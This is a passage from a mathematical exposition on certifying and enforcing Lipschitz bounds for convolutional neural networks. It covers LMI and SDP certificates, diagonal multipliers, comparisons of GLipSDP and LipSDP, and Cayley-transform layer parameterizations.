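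The LMI keeps the form it had for one axis, with P = [ P₁, 0 ; 0, P₂ ]. P₁ and P₂ can be full matrices, but the off-diagonal blocks must be zero. A nonzero block P₁₂ would add the term 2Δx₁ᵀP₁₂Δx₂. This term would combine two states at the same pixel before the step, but a state at the pixel below with one at the pixel on the right after the step. These terms would not cancel in the sum, so we could conclude nothing about the supplies.

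A small kernel shows how badly this can go wrong. Let the layer subtract the pixel above from the pixel on the left,

y[i₁, i₂] = u[i₁, i₂−1] − u[i₁−1, i₂].

On an image whose rows alternate between 1 and −1, every output away from the edges has size 2, so no bound below 2 can hold for all image sizes. In the compact realization, the next x₁ is −u, the next x₂ is u, and y = x₁ + x₂. Suppose P could have off-diagonal entries, as in P = [ 1, 1 ; 1, 1 ]. The stored quantity would then be (Δx₁ + Δx₂)² = Δy² before the step and (−Δu + Δu)² = 0 after it, so the LMI would hold with ρ = 0, as if the output did not depend on the input. (This P has a zero eigenvalue, but adding a tiny multiple of the identity makes it positive definite and raises ρ only slightly.) The error comes from canceling −Δu against Δu, although the two values go to different pixels. With P₁ = P₂ = 2 and no off-diagonal block,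 the LMI gives the correct value, ρ = 2.

Pauli and colleagues extend the proof to any number of axes. They also point out that the gain matrices enter the LMI in the same way as the blocks of P, so X_in and X_out are the storage matrices along the layers if we count these as another axis. They note that the LMI for a linear convolution is always sufficient, but is guaranteed to be necessary only when there is one signal axis.

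### Two 2×2 kernels

With one channel and a 2×2 kernel, both states are single numbers, and so are P₁ and P₂. The next x₁ is K[1,1]x₂ + K[1,0]u, the next x₂ is u, and the output is x₁ + K[0,1]x₂ + K[0,0]u. Leaving out the Δ signs, the condition for a Lipschitz bound ρ is that for all x₁, x₂ and u

P₁x₁² + P₂x₂² + ρ²u² ≥ P₁(K[1,1]x₂ + K[1,0]u)² + P₂u² + (x₁ + K[0,1]x₂ + K[0,0]u)².

Since x₁ appears in only two places, one can insert the value of x₁ that makes the inequality hardest to satisfy. For P₁ > 1 this leaves

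P₂x₂² + (ρ² − P₂)u² ≥ P₁(K[1,1]x₂ + K[1,0]u)² + P₁/(P₁ − 1) · (K[0,1]x₂ + K[0,0]u)².

The lower row of the kernel has weight P₁, and the upper row has weight P₁/(P₁ − 1). Reducing P₁ decreases the weight on the lower row and increases the weight on the upper row. At P₁ = 2 both weights are 2, which suits a kernel whose two rows are equally strong.

Take first the kernel whose four taps are all 1/4, which replaces each pixel with the average of a 2×2 block. With P₁ = 2, the right-hand side is (x₂ + u)²/4. This is never more than x₂²/2 + u²/2, so P₂ = 1/2 and ρ = 1 satisfy the condition. To verify the result, insert these values into the original inequality. The left side minus the right side is

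(x₁ − (x₂ + u)/4)² + (x₂ − u)²/4,

a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The bound of 1 is also the smallest possible, because averaging leaves a constant image unchanged except at its edges.

Changing one sign makes the calculation more interesting. Let the kernel be k·[ 1, 1 ; 1, −1 ] with k > 0. With P₁ = 2, the right-hand side becomes

2k²(u − x₂)² + 2k²(u + x₂)² = 4k²x₂² + 4k²u².

Here P₂ = 4k² and ρ² − P₂ = 4k², so ρ² = 8k² and the bound is 2√2·k, or about 2.83k. With these values, the left side of the original inequality exceeds the right side by (x₁ − k(x₂ + u))².

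The kernel's frequency response confirms that this bound is the exact gain on large images. The response is the factor by which the layer scales a wave pattern, and one obtains it by inserting complex numbers of size 1 for the delays z₁⁻¹ and z₂⁻¹ in the transfer function

k(1 + z₂⁻¹ + z₁⁻¹ − z₁⁻¹z₂⁻¹).

If both delays equal the imaginary unit j, the result is k(2 + 2j), which has size 2√2·k. The LMI rules out anything larger, so this is the peak. In a pattern with these frequencies, the pixel values depend only on i₁ + i₂ and repeat the cycle 1, 0, −1, 0. The outputs then repeat the cycle 2k, 2k, −2k, −2k. The mean square is 1/2 for the input and 4k² for the output, a ratio of 8k².

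Summing the absolute values of the taps is quicker but gives a bound of 4k, which is about 41 per cent too high. That bound would be exact only if some input pattern made all four terms reinforce each other at every pixel, and the single minus sign prevents that. A designer who wants the layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can use k up to 0.25 with this bound, but up to about 0.354 with the LMI.

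### Adding the activation

In a network, an activation function σ follows the convolution and maps its output v = Cx + Du + b to y = σ(v). Because σ is not linear, the matrices A, B, C and D cannot represent it, so the proof uses an inequality in its place.

Suppose that the slope of σ always lies between 0 and 1. The argument given earlier for a single weight with ReLU then applies in each channel j and gives

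Δyⱼ(Δvⱼ − Δyⱼ) ≥ 0.

Multiply this by 2λⱼ, where λⱼ is any positive number, and add over the channels. With the numbers λⱼ on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the multiplier, the result is the slope constraint

2ΔyᵀΛ(Δv − Δy) ≥ 0.

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all satisfy the condition that the slope stays between 0 and 1. The upper bound is loose for the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. GELU does not satisfy the condition, because its slope rises to about 1.13 and falls to about −0.13.

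The one-step inequality requires the supply plus the storage before the step, minus the storage after it, to be at least zero. Now demand more, namely that this quantity is at least as large as the left side of the slope constraint:

s(Δu, Δy) + V(Δx) − V(AΔx + BΔu) ≥ 2ΔyᵀΛ(Δv − Δy).

Since the right side is never negative for a real activation, the one-step inequality follows. Insert Δv = CΔx + DΔu and require the inequality for all values of Δx, Δu and Δy, as if the three were independent. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression, and its matrix must have no negative eigenvalue. This is the layer LMI, with its blocks laid out by the vectors they multiply:

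| | Δx | Δu | Δy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δx | P − AᵀPA | −AᵀPB | −CᵀΛ |
| Δu | −BᵀPA | X_in − BᵀPB | −DᵀΛ |
| Δy | −ΛC | −ΛD | 2Λ − X_out |

The single P at the top left comes from the storage before the step, and the four blocks with A and B come from the storage after it. X_in and −X_out are the matrices in the two terms of the supply rate. The blocks with C and D come from the product of Δy and Δv in the slope constraint, and 2Λ comes from the product of Δy with itself.

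We prove the certificate by multiplying the matrix from both sides by the vector (Δx, Δu, Δy), dropping the slope term and summing over all pixels as before. For two axes, P again consists of the separate blocks P₁ and P₂. A 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 256 state entries, so its layer LMI has 256 + 64 + 64 = 384 rows. A fully connected layer has no state, so only the four bottom-right blocks remain, with the weight matrix W in place of D.

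For the two-tap filter (2, −1) followed by ReLU, the values P = 3, X_in = 9, X_out = 1 and Λ = 1 give the matrix

[ 3, 0, 1 ; 0, 6, −2 ; 1, −2, 1 ].

Its quadratic form is (Δx − 2Δu + Δy)² + 2(Δx + Δu)², so it has no negative eigenvalue and the bound of 3 still holds with the activation in place. Choosing Λ = 2 would give a looser bound of √12, or about 3.46, the same bound as for the single weight w = 3 with λ = 2.

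The Schur complement shows why Λ = 1 is the right choice. Eliminating Δy from the layer LMI leaves the LMI for the convolution alone, except that Λ(2Λ − X_out)⁻¹Λ replaces X_out. This matrix is never smaller than X_out, and equals it exactly when Λ = X_out. If X_out is diagonal, we can choose Λ = X_out, and the activation then leaves the convolution's LMI unchanged. For a single layer with X_out = I, the full LMI therefore gives the same Lipschitz bound as the LMI without the activation. The activation can make a difference only if X_out has off-diagonal entries, as it may between two layers of a network.

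### Why the multiplier must be diagonal

If Λ could be any positive definite matrix, one could always set Λ = X_out, and the activation would never weaken a bound. Fazlyab and colleagues allowed such full multipliers in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the SDP for fully connected networks. Pauli and colleagues report that this was an error, which Pauli, Koch and colleagues later corrected in *Training Robust Neural Networks Using Lipschitz Bounds*.

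Two ReLU channels are enough to show the error. Set Λ, X_in and X_out all equal to

[ 1, −1/2 ; −1/2, 1 ],

and let the weight matrix be the identity, so that the layer consists of ReLU alone. The LMI for a fully connected layer is then [ Λ, −Λ ; −Λ, Λ ] ⪰ 0. It holds, because its quadratic form is (Δu − Δy)ᵀΛ(Δu − Δy). If the slope constraint were valid for this Λ, it would follow that ReLU never increases the weighted size ΔᵀΛΔ of a difference.

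When the input moves from (0, −1/2) to (1, 0), it changes by (1, 1/2), which has weighted size 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), a change of weighted size 1, so ReLU has increased the weighted size. The off-diagonal entries of Λ multiply the output change in one channel by the gap Δv − Δy in another, and the slopes of the two activations do not determine the sign of that product.

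This can produce a false certificate for a whole network. Let S be the symmetric square root of Λ, and consider the network Sσ(S⁻¹u). The full multiplier would certify a Lipschitz bound of 1, but the two points above show that the true constant is at least √(4/3), or about 1.15. Pauli and colleagues connect the problem to Kulkarni and Safonov's 2002 result that only linear operations are compatible with full multipliers of this kind.

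The diagonal entries of Λ can differ between channels. They could also differ between pixels, since the slope constraint holds at each pixel separately, but Pauli and colleagues use the same Λ at every pixel so that one LMI of fixed size covers the whole image.

### Why one certificate covers every image size

The layer LMI does not contain the height or width of the image. Gramlich and colleagues place the image on a grid that extends without end downwards and to the right, and fill the rest of the grid with zeros. For two images of equal size, Δu is then zero outside a finite rectangle. Because the kernel has finite memory, Δy is zero outside a slightly larger rectangle. If the layer has a bias, its output far from the image is σ(b) instead of zero, but this value is the same for both images and drops out of the difference. A large enough rectangle therefore contains every nonzero term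 of the sum, and

the sum of ΔyᵀX_outΔy over all pixels ≤ the sum of ΔuᵀX_inΔu over all pixels.

This inequality is the certificate for full padding. It also holds for "same" padding and for no padding, since discarding outputs cannot increase the left side when X_out is positive definite. This is true whichever outputs the layer discards, so the argument also covers kernels that the software centres on the current pixel.

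The same calculation works for circular padding. If the input is periodic, so is the state, because it depends on only a few earlier inputs. The storage leaving one period at the right edge then equals the storage entering it at the left edge, and the same holds for the bottom and top edges. The storage terms therefore cancel completely in the sum over one period, and the supplies again add up to at least zero.

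A certificate that holds for every input size can't be smaller than the largest gain at any size. For the earlier filter y[i] = u[i] + u[i−1], the LMI gives P = 2 and ρ = 2, although the filter's norm is lower on short signals with zero padding.

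## Certifying a whole trained network

Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's output as its input, so certificates for single layers can form a chain. Number the layers from 1 to m and give every boundary between two layers one gain matrix. X₁ weighs the output of layer 1 and also the input of layer 2, X₂ does the same between layers 2 and 3, and so on. X₀ weighs the network's input and Xₘ its final output. Let Vₖ be the weighted size of a difference at boundary k, which is the sum of ΔᵀXₖΔ over all pixels. If layer k satisfies its LMI with X_in = Xₖ₋₁ and X_out = Xₖ, then Vₖ ≤ Vₖ₋₁. Together the layers give

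Vₘ ≤ Vₘ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ V₁ ≤ V₀.

With X₀ = ρ²I and Xₘ = I, this chain implies that the squared output change is at most ρ² times the squared input change, so ρ is a Lipschitz bound for the network. Summing the supplies of all layers gives the same result, because the intermediate Vₖ cancel, as the stored quantities do between neighbouring pixels.

### The estimation program

The intermediate gain matrices do not appear in the final inequality, so any matrices that satisfy all the layer conditions will do. The best bound comes from searching over them:

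minimize ρ² subject to X₀ = ρ²I, Xₘ = I and the layer LMI for every k = 1, …, m.

The unknowns are ρ², the gain matrices X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁, and each layer's P and Λ. When the trained weights are fixed, every condition is linear in these unknowns, so certifying the network is an SDP. A 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels contributes 18,656 unknowns: 16,512 in P, 2,080 in the gain matrix at its output, and 64 in Λ.

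If every Xₖ had to be a multiple of the identity, the smallest possible ρ would be the product of the bounds that the LMI gives for each layer separately. The SDP always allows such matrices, so its result is never worse than this product. It improves on the product when a gain matrix weights some directions in channel space more than others.

### The cosine network

For the earlier cosine network, f(u) = tanh(1 − u) − tanh(−1 − u) − 0.5, one can check by hand how the SDP lowers the product bound of 2 to 1. The weights are W₁ = (−1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, −1). If Δy₁ and Δy₂ are the changes in the two hidden units, the output changes by Δy₁ − Δy₂. The square of this is the weighted size of the hidden change when

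X₁ = W₂ᵀW₂ = [ 1, −1 ; −1, 1 ].

The last layer has no activation, so it only needs X₁ − W₂ᵀW₂ ⪰ 0, which holds with equality. For the first layer, take Λ = I and ρ = 1. Its LMI then requires that

[ ρ², −W₁ᵀΛ ; −ΛW₁, 2Λ − X₁ ] = [ 1, 1, 1 ; 1, 1, 1 ; 1, 1, 1 ]

has no negative eigenvalue. The quadratic form of this matrix is (Δu + Δy₁ + Δy₂)², so the condition holds and the network has Lipschitz bound 1.

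The first layer moves both hidden units equally, in the direction (1, 1). The last layer maps that direction to zero and responds only to changes along (1, −1), so without the activations f would be constant. With them, one unit may pass the change on while the other is saturated and blocks it, but the output still changes by no more than |Δu|. The product bound allows for a hidden change of size √2·|Δu| along (1, −1), which cannot happen because the two units never move in opposite directions.

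The proof assumes only that the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, so it also covers ReLU. With ReLU and the same biases, only the first unit is active for inputs between −1 and 1, so the slope of f there is −1 and the bound is exact. With tanh, the steepest slope of f is about 0.93, so the bound is 7 per cent too high.

A gain matrix should be positive definite, but X₁ is singular because it maps (1, 1) to zero. The chain of inequalities still holds, but formulas that invert X₁ fail. Adding a small multiple of the identity makes X₁ positive definite. With X₁ = W₂ᵀW₂ + εI and Λ = (1 + ε/2)I, every entry of the block 2Λ − X₁ is still 1, and the LMI holds for ρ = 1 + ε/2. The bound is 1.005 for ε = 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

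### Pooling

Many networks contain pooling layers, which shrink an image by replacing each window of pixels with one value per channel. Pauli and colleagues derived conditions for the two common kinds in their work on one-dimensional networks.

Average pooling takes the mean of the ℓ pixels in each window. The square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of μ = 1/√ℓ when the windows do not overlap. Averaging is linear and treats all channels alike, so mixing the channels before or after it gives the same result. The inequality therefore holds for any gain matrix, and one can set X_in = μ²X_out. This is equivalent to leaving the layer out of the SDP and multiplying the final bound by μ, which is 1/2 for a 2×2 window.

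Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each window and has Lipschitz constant 1 if the windows do not overlap. However, it chooses the largest value separately in each channel, which rules out most gain matrices. Suppose a window has two pixels with two channels, where the first pixel is (5, 0) and the second is (0, 5). The pooled value is (5, 5). Raising both channels of the first pixel by 1 gives (6, 1), and the pooled value becomes (6, 5). Under the matrix X₁ = [ 1, −1 ; −1, 1 ] from the cosine network, the input change (1, 1) has weighted size 0, but the output change (1, 0) has weighted size 1. Scaling X₁ at the input does not help, because the input change still has weighted size 0. Diagonal gain matrices avoid this problem because each channel then needs only its own inequality.

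This restriction can make the bound much looser. Suppose that X₁ in the cosine network had to be diagonal, with entries a and b. The last layer would require 1/a + 1/b ≤ 1, and the first would require ρ² ≥ a + b. The smallest possible ρ would then be 2, at a = b = 2, which is the same as the product bound. Pauli and colleagues write that a diagonal matrix loses "the information of the worst-case direction".

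If the windows overlap, one pixel can be the maximum in several of them. With 3×3 windows and stride 2, as in AlexNet, a pixel can belong to four windows. Changing that pixel by 1 can change four outputs by 1 each, so μ = 2 and the gain matrix at the input must be at least four times the one at the output.

Sorting activations restrict the gain matrices less severely. GroupSort divides the channels into groups and sorts the values within each group. Pauli and colleagues allow gain matrices that have no entries linking different groups and take the form λI + γJ within each group, where λ ≥ 0 and J is a matrix of ones. The λI term is valid because sorting cannot increase the norm of a difference, and the γJ term is valid because sorting leaves the sum of a group unchanged. The matrix X₁ of the cosine network is 2I − J, which has this form. If sorting replaced tanh there, the SDP would give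 a bound of 0. This bound is correct because the two hidden values 1 − u and −1 − u always differ by 2, so f would be constant.

### From image to vector

Image classifiers usually end with fully connected layers, which take a single vector as input. Flattening stacks the channel values of all pixels into this vector. The values don't change, so the weighted size stays the same if the vector's gain matrix is block diagonal, with one copy of the image's gain matrix X for each pixel. Gramlich and colleagues join the convolutional and fully connected parts of a network this way.

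Because of the repetition, the matrix in the SDP must give every pixel the same weight and cannot relate one pixel to another. In the network that Gramlich and colleagues tested, the first fully connected layer receives 16×16 pixels with five channels, a vector of 1,280 entries. A general symmetric matrix of that size has 819,840 free entries, whereas a repeated 5×5 matrix has 15.

For example, let the one-channel convolution y[i] = u[i] + u[i−1] act on a signal of length 16, and let a final layer add up the 16 outputs with alternating signs. Each input except the last enters two neighbouring outputs, which the final layer adds with opposite signs, so it cancels. The result is minus the last input, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. With one channel, X is a single number x. The final layer requires x ≥ 16 and the convolution requires ρ² ≥ 4x, so the bound is 8. A full 16×16 gain matrix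 would give 1, but the certificate would then be specific to this signal length.

### Skip connections

A residual layer adds its input to the output of a small network, y = u + W₂σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂. The simplest bound adds the Lipschitz constants of the two paths. Pauli and colleagues instead insert the whole expression into the inequality and require

[ X_in − X_out, −W₁ᵀΛ − X_outW₂ ; −ΛW₁ − W₂ᵀX_out, 2Λ − W₂ᵀX_outW₂ ] ⪰ 0.

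With one input, W₁ = 1, W₂ = −1, no biases and ReLU, the layer computes u − max(u, 0) = min(u, 0), which has Lipschitz constant 1. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the paths gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2. In the LMI, choosing Λ = X_out = 1 makes the off-diagonal entries vanish and leaves ρ² − 1 ≥ 0, so the bound is 1. For a chain of eight such layers, multiplying the path sums gives 2⁸ = 256, while the chained LMIs still give 1.

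### One inequality per layer or one for the network

LipSDP, Fazlyab and colleagues' SDP for fully connected networks, uses one large matrix for all layers. Gramlich and colleagues also built a single matrix for all the convolutional layers. Pauli and colleagues instead derived one condition per layer by treating the network's depth as time and applying dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step.

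In its exact form, their recursion starts with the squared distance between two network outputs. It then works backward through the layers, giving each pair of inputs to a layer the value of the corresponding pair of outputs. At the first layer, every pair of network inputs has a value, and the largest ratio of this value to the squared distance between the inputs is the square of the Lipschitz constant. Computing with these functions is infeasible for a real network, so Pauli and colleagues replace each one with a quadratic upper bound, the Vₖ of the chain.

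For a fully connected network with fixed multipliers one can write out the backward recursion explicitly. It starts with Xₘ₋₁ = WₘᵀWₘ at the last layer and continues with

Xₖ₋₁ = WₖᵀΛₖ(2Λₖ − Xₖ)⁻¹ΛₖWₖ.

The largest eigenvalue of the resulting X₀ is ρ². Any diagonal multipliers for which 2Λₖ − Xₖ is positive definite give a valid bound. In the cosine network, Λ = λI with λ > 1 gives ρ² = λ, which again approaches 1 as λ does. If the multipliers are chosen one layer at a time and never revised, a choice that looks good at a late layer may be bad for earlier ones. The SDP avoids this by optimizing all layers together.

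Splitting the large matrix condition into separate conditions does not by itself loosen the bound. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the large matrix has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it. Eliminating the last block with the Schur complement changes only the adjacent block, and this change supplies a suitable gain matrix for the boundary between the two layers. Pauli and colleagues repeat this step down to the input to prove that, for fully connected networks, the separate conditions give the same bound as LipSDP. They state that a similar argument relates their method to the single matrix of Gramlich and colleagues.

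The bounds are loose for other reasons. The slope constraint allows combinations of slopes that the real activations never produce, as with tanh in the cosine network. The functions Vₖ are quadratic, unlike the exact ones. Convolutional layers need the same gain matrix at every pixel, and their certificates must hold for every image size. Rewriting each convolution as a fully connected layer would remove these last two restrictions but bring back the huge matrices that the state-space form avoids.

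### Experiments

Pauli and colleagues first tested their method on one-dimensional networks. One had three convolutional layers with random weights, kernels of width three, and 3, 5 and 10 output channels. They compared their method with two versions of LipSDP, one with a multiplier for each neuron and a faster one with a single multiplier for each layer. On short signals, both versions gave smaller bounds than the state-space method. Beyond a signal length of 15, the state-space method outperformed the faster version, while LipSDP's computing times rose steeply. In six further networks, which also had pooling and fully connected layers, the state-space bounds were comparable to those of LipSDP, took a small fraction of the computing time, and were clearly below the product of the spectral norms. Neither test used a named dataset, so the results are better evidence of how the method scales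 than of how it performs on networks in use.

Gramlich and colleagues compared the state-space method with two methods that ignore the convolutional structure, using 100 random 3×3 kernels with one channel. They estimated that the computation for LipSDP grows with the 11th power of the image's side length, and the computation for the norm of the layer's full matrix T with the 8th power, so doubling the side length would multiply the computation by about 2,000 and 250, respectively. The state-space method took the same time regardless of image size. LipSDP and the norm of T gave the exact Lipschitz constant for a given image size, while the compact Roesser realization gave a somewhat higher bound on average. The larger realization, which stores many pixels twice, gave bounds that appeared to be exact for images of unlimited size, though Gramlich and colleagues had no explanation for this.

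They also trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. It has a 9×9 and a 5×5 convolution with five output channels each, a fully connected layer with 50 units, an output layer with 10, and ReLU activations in between. It misclassified 0.88 per cent of the test images. They ran the comparison on the original 28×28 images and on versions reduced to 14×14:

| Image size | Method | Lipschitz bound | Solve time |
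|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | State-space SDP | 23.9 | 82.7 s |
| 14×14 | LipSDP | 12.0 | 334 s |
| 14×14 | Norms of the full layer matrices | 43.0 | 0.01 s |
| 28×28 | State-space SDP | 18.9 | 1,550 s |
| 28×28 | LipSDP | none (out of memory) | – |
| 28×28 | Norms of the full layer matrices | 47.3 | 0.6 s |

The two image sizes require different fully connected weights, so bounds are comparable only within a size. On the small images, the state-space bound is about half the norm-based bound but twice the LipSDP bound. Gramlich and colleagues suspect the gap to LipSDP arises because the kernels are large relative to a 14×14 image and because the step from convolutional to fully connected layers may loosen the bound.

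On the full images, the state-space bound (ρ = 18.9) is 2.5 times smaller than the norm-based one (ρ = 47.3). For the earlier perturbation size of 36/255, a prediction is certified with the state-space bound if its top score leads by 3.8, compared with 9.4 for the norm-based bound. The state-space bound took 26 minutes to compute, while the norm-based one took less than a second. The convolutional part of the SDP does not grow with the image, but the LMI for the first fully connected layer does, because the flattened vector gets longer.

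Pauli and colleagues' GLipSDP method uses one inequality per layer and aims to reduce the computation that deep networks need. In tests on a notebook computer with 32 GB of memory, it gave the same bounds as LipSDP for fully connected networks with random weights, as expected from the proof. These bounds were lower than those of LipLT, which transforms the activations and needs no SDP. They scaled the weights so that the norm product was always 1, and the SDP bounds fell further below this value as the networks became deeper. LipSDP was faster for networks of up to 8 layers, because splitting the inequality adds gain matrices as unknowns, but GLipSDP was faster for deeper ones. Using one inequality for each group of several layers was faster still. With 32 layers of 32 neurons, the fastest choice was eight groups of four layers, and with 64 neurons per layer it was four groups of eight.

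The convolutional tests used networks trained on MNIST, with 2 to 16 convolutional layers, 8 to 32 channels and 14×14 inputs to these layers. LipSDP ran out of memory on all but the smallest network. GLipSDP matched the bounds of Gramlich and colleagues' single-matrix method and was faster, by a margin that grew with depth. Here too, both methods gave lower bounds than LipLT and far lower ones than the norm product.

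Pauli and colleagues then bounded the Lipschitz constants of complete MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained with weight decay to keep those constants reasonably low. Wherever GLipSDP could process the whole network, it gave the lowest upper bound. Its best result was for an 18-layer fully connected residual network, where the bound came very close to a lower bound found by numerical search. This network has no convolutions, so the restrictions that come with them don't apply.

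GLipSDP ran out of memory on two networks, one with four convolutional layers of 32 to 64 channels and three fully connected layers, and another with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Pauli and colleagues therefore cut each network into parts, bounded each part with its own SDP and multiplied the bounds. This amounts to forcing the gain matrix at each cut to be a multiple of the identity. The resulting bounds were still much tighter than the norm product for both networks, and also tighter than LipLT's for the four-convolution network.

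Cutting also made it possible to run LipSDP on some of the classifiers. On LeNet-5, an early and very small digit classifier, LipSDP gave a lower bound than GLipSDP when both were applied to parts of the network, even though LipSDP needed one more cut. GLipSDP's restrictions on convolutional layers evidently raised the bound more than the extra cut did. On the four-convolution network, GLipSDP kept all four convolutions together and reached a much lower bound than LipSDP, which had to treat each one separately, but GLipSDP's computation took longer. In 2024 Pauli and colleagues still described scaling SDP-based estimation to deep, state-of-the-art networks as an open research problem.

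## Building 1-D layers that satisfy the bound for every parameter value

*Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas that first compute the certifying matrices from free variables and then compute a kernel that fits them, whereas an SDP searches for matrices that certify a finished kernel. In this construction, each layer receives a gain matrix X_in from the previous layer and passes a new one, X_out, to the next. The first layer receives ρ²I, where ρ is the desired Lipschitz bound. Because the formulas produce a certificate along with the weights, every network that the optimizer visits during training has Lipschitz bound ρ.

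The one-dimensional realization suits this plan because A and B contain no weights. All the taps are in the row Ĉ = [ C, D ] = [ K[r], …, K[1], K[0] ], and the layer LMI becomes

[ F, −ĈᵀΛ ; −ΛĈ, 2Λ − X_out ] ⪰ 0, with F = [ P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB ; −BᵀPA, X_in − BᵀPB ].

F contains the storage and input terms of the one-step inequality, and the output term can be at most F's quadratic form. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* had already solved the fully connected case, where X_in replaces F and the weight matrix W replaces Ĉ. A convolution also requires finding a P that makes F positive definite.

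### The Cayley transform

The kernel formula needs two matrices U and V with UᵀU + VᵀV = I. Stacked on top of each other, they form a matrix whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. An ordinary gradient step would break this condition. The Cayley transform avoids the problem by letting the optimizer change a square matrix Y and a matrix Z with equally many columns, both without any restriction, and computing

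M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ, U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M), V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

Pauli and colleagues take this rectangular version from *Random orthogonal matrices and the Cayley transform* (Jauch, Hoff and Dunson, 2018), which uses it to simulate random matrices with orthonormal columns.

The inverse always exists. For any nonzero vector z, the terms with Y and Yᵀ cancel in zᵀ(I + M)z and leave ‖z‖² + ‖Zz‖², which is positive, so I + M cannot map z to zero. To check the condition on U and V, note that M + Mᵀ = 2ZᵀZ. Therefore

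(I − M)ᵀ(I − M) + 4ZᵀZ = I + 2ZᵀZ + MᵀM = (I + M)ᵀ(I + M).

Multiplying by (I + M)⁻¹ on the right and by its transpose on the left gives UᵀU + VᵀV = I.

If U, V and Z are single numbers, Y cancels, and the transform gives U = (1 − z²)/(1 + z²) and V = 2z/(1 + z²). These are the cosine and sine of an angle θ with z = tan(θ/2). Multiplying V by ρ gives the formula used earlier to keep a single weight between −ρ and ρ. The transform cannot reach the point U = −1, V = 0, which would require an infinite z.

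The same gap exists for larger matrices. *Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks with Scaled Cayley Transform* (2017) notes that the square version cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with eigenvalue −1. Matrices close to the gap need very large parameters. In the paper's 2×2 example, which has eigenvalues of about −0.99999 ± 0.00447j, the off-diagonal entries of Y − Yᵀ must be about ±447. Multiplying the transform's output by a suitable diagonal matrix of ±1 entries closes the gap. *Adaptive Localized Cayley Parametrization for Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (2023) describes the missing matrices as points at infinity in the parameter space. The transform can come arbitrarily close to each missing matrix.

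### A storage matrix from the Gramian

In control theory, the controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs can drive a system's state in each direction. It is the sum of the matrices AᵏBBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵏ over all k ≥ 0. Pauli and colleagues weight the input with X_in⁻¹ and add a free part. With a square matrix H of any values and a small constant ε > 0, they set

S = BX_in⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI,

T = S + ASAᵀ + … + Aʳ⁻¹S(Aᵀ)ʳ⁻¹, P = T⁻¹.

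The sum is finite because A only shifts stored inputs, so Aʳ = 0. Mathematicians call such a matrix nilpotent.

Multiplying T by A on the left and by Aᵀ on the right turns each term of the sum into the next one, and the last term into zero. Hence T − ATAᵀ = S, which is a Lyapunov equation. Inserting S gives

T − ATAᵀ − BX_in⁻¹Bᵀ = HᵀH + εI,

and the right side is positive definite. Two Schur complements of the matrix

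[ P, 0, Aᵀ ; 0, X_in, Bᵀ ; A, B, T ]

now complete the proof. Since P⁻¹ = T, eliminating its first two blocks leaves the left side of the equation above, so the whole matrix is positive definite. Eliminating its last block instead leaves F, which must therefore be positive definite too.

A one-channel kernel with three taps shows what H does. Let ρ = 1 and let HᵀH be diagonal. Then P is diagonal as well, with an entry p₁ for the older stored input and p₂ for the newer one, and

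F = diag(p₁, p₂ − p₁, 1 − p₂).

The three entries correspond to the taps K[2], K[1] and K[0] and always add up to 1, so H determines how that total is divided among the taps. If H = 0 and ε is tiny, p₁ and p₂ are both close to 1, and the oldest tap, K[2], gets almost all of the total. If HᵀH + εI = diag(3/2, 1/2), then P = diag(1/3, 2/3) and each tap gets a third.

### From free variables to a kernel

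The full procedure for a convolution followed by an activation has six steps:

1. Take X_in from the previous layer, or ρ²I at the start.
2. Compute T from X_in and H, and invert it to get P.
3. Form F and factor it as F = L_FᵀL_F with a Cholesky decomposition, which gives a triangular L_F.
4. Apply the Cayley transform to Y and Z to get U and V.
5. With a diagonal matrix Γ of free variables, compute the kernel Ĉ = √2·Γ⁻¹VᵀL_F.
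6. Pass on X_out = LᵀL, where L = √2·UΓ.

The bias is a further free variable and does not affect the bound. To prove that the kernel satisfies the layer LMI, set Λ = Γ². Because L_F F⁻¹L_Fᵀ = I, the factors L_F cancel in

ΛĈF⁻¹ĈᵀΛ = 2ΓVᵀVΓ.

Adding X_out = 2ΓUᵀUΓ to ΛĈF⁻¹ĈᵀΛ gives 2Γ(UᵀU + VᵀV)Γ = 2Λ. The Schur complement 2Λ − X_out − ΛĈF⁻¹ĈᵀΛ is therefore zero, so the LMI holds. No larger X_out would satisfy the LMI for the chosen P and Λ.

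The earlier filter y[i] = 2u[i] − u[i−1], followed by ReLU, provides a test. Let ρ = 3, h² + ε = 2/9 (where h is the single entry of H), Γ = 1 and Z = (−0.239, 0.338)ᵀ. The steps then give:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gramian T | 1/9 + 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Storage matrix P | 1/T | 3 |
| Block F | diag(P, 9 − P) | diag(3, 6) |
| Factor L_F | square roots of the entries | diag(√3, √6) |
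| Cayley transform | M = ZᵀZ = 0.172 | U = 0.707, V = (−0.408, 0.577)ᵀ |
| Kernel (K[1], K[0]) | √2·VᵀL_F | (−1, 2) |
| Gain matrix X_out | 2U² | 1 |

P, Λ and X_out are the same values that certified this filter earlier. The gain matrix has fallen from 9 to 1, so this layer accounts for the whole factor of 3, and the layers after it must together have Lipschitz bound 1.

Fully connected layers follow the same steps with X_in in place of F. The final layer has no activation and uses W = VᵀL_in, where L_in is the previous layer's L. With average pooling, the designer first divides ρ by the pooling's Lipschitz constant. For windows of two samples, a target of ρ = 10 for the whole network leaves a bound of 14.1 for the other layers.

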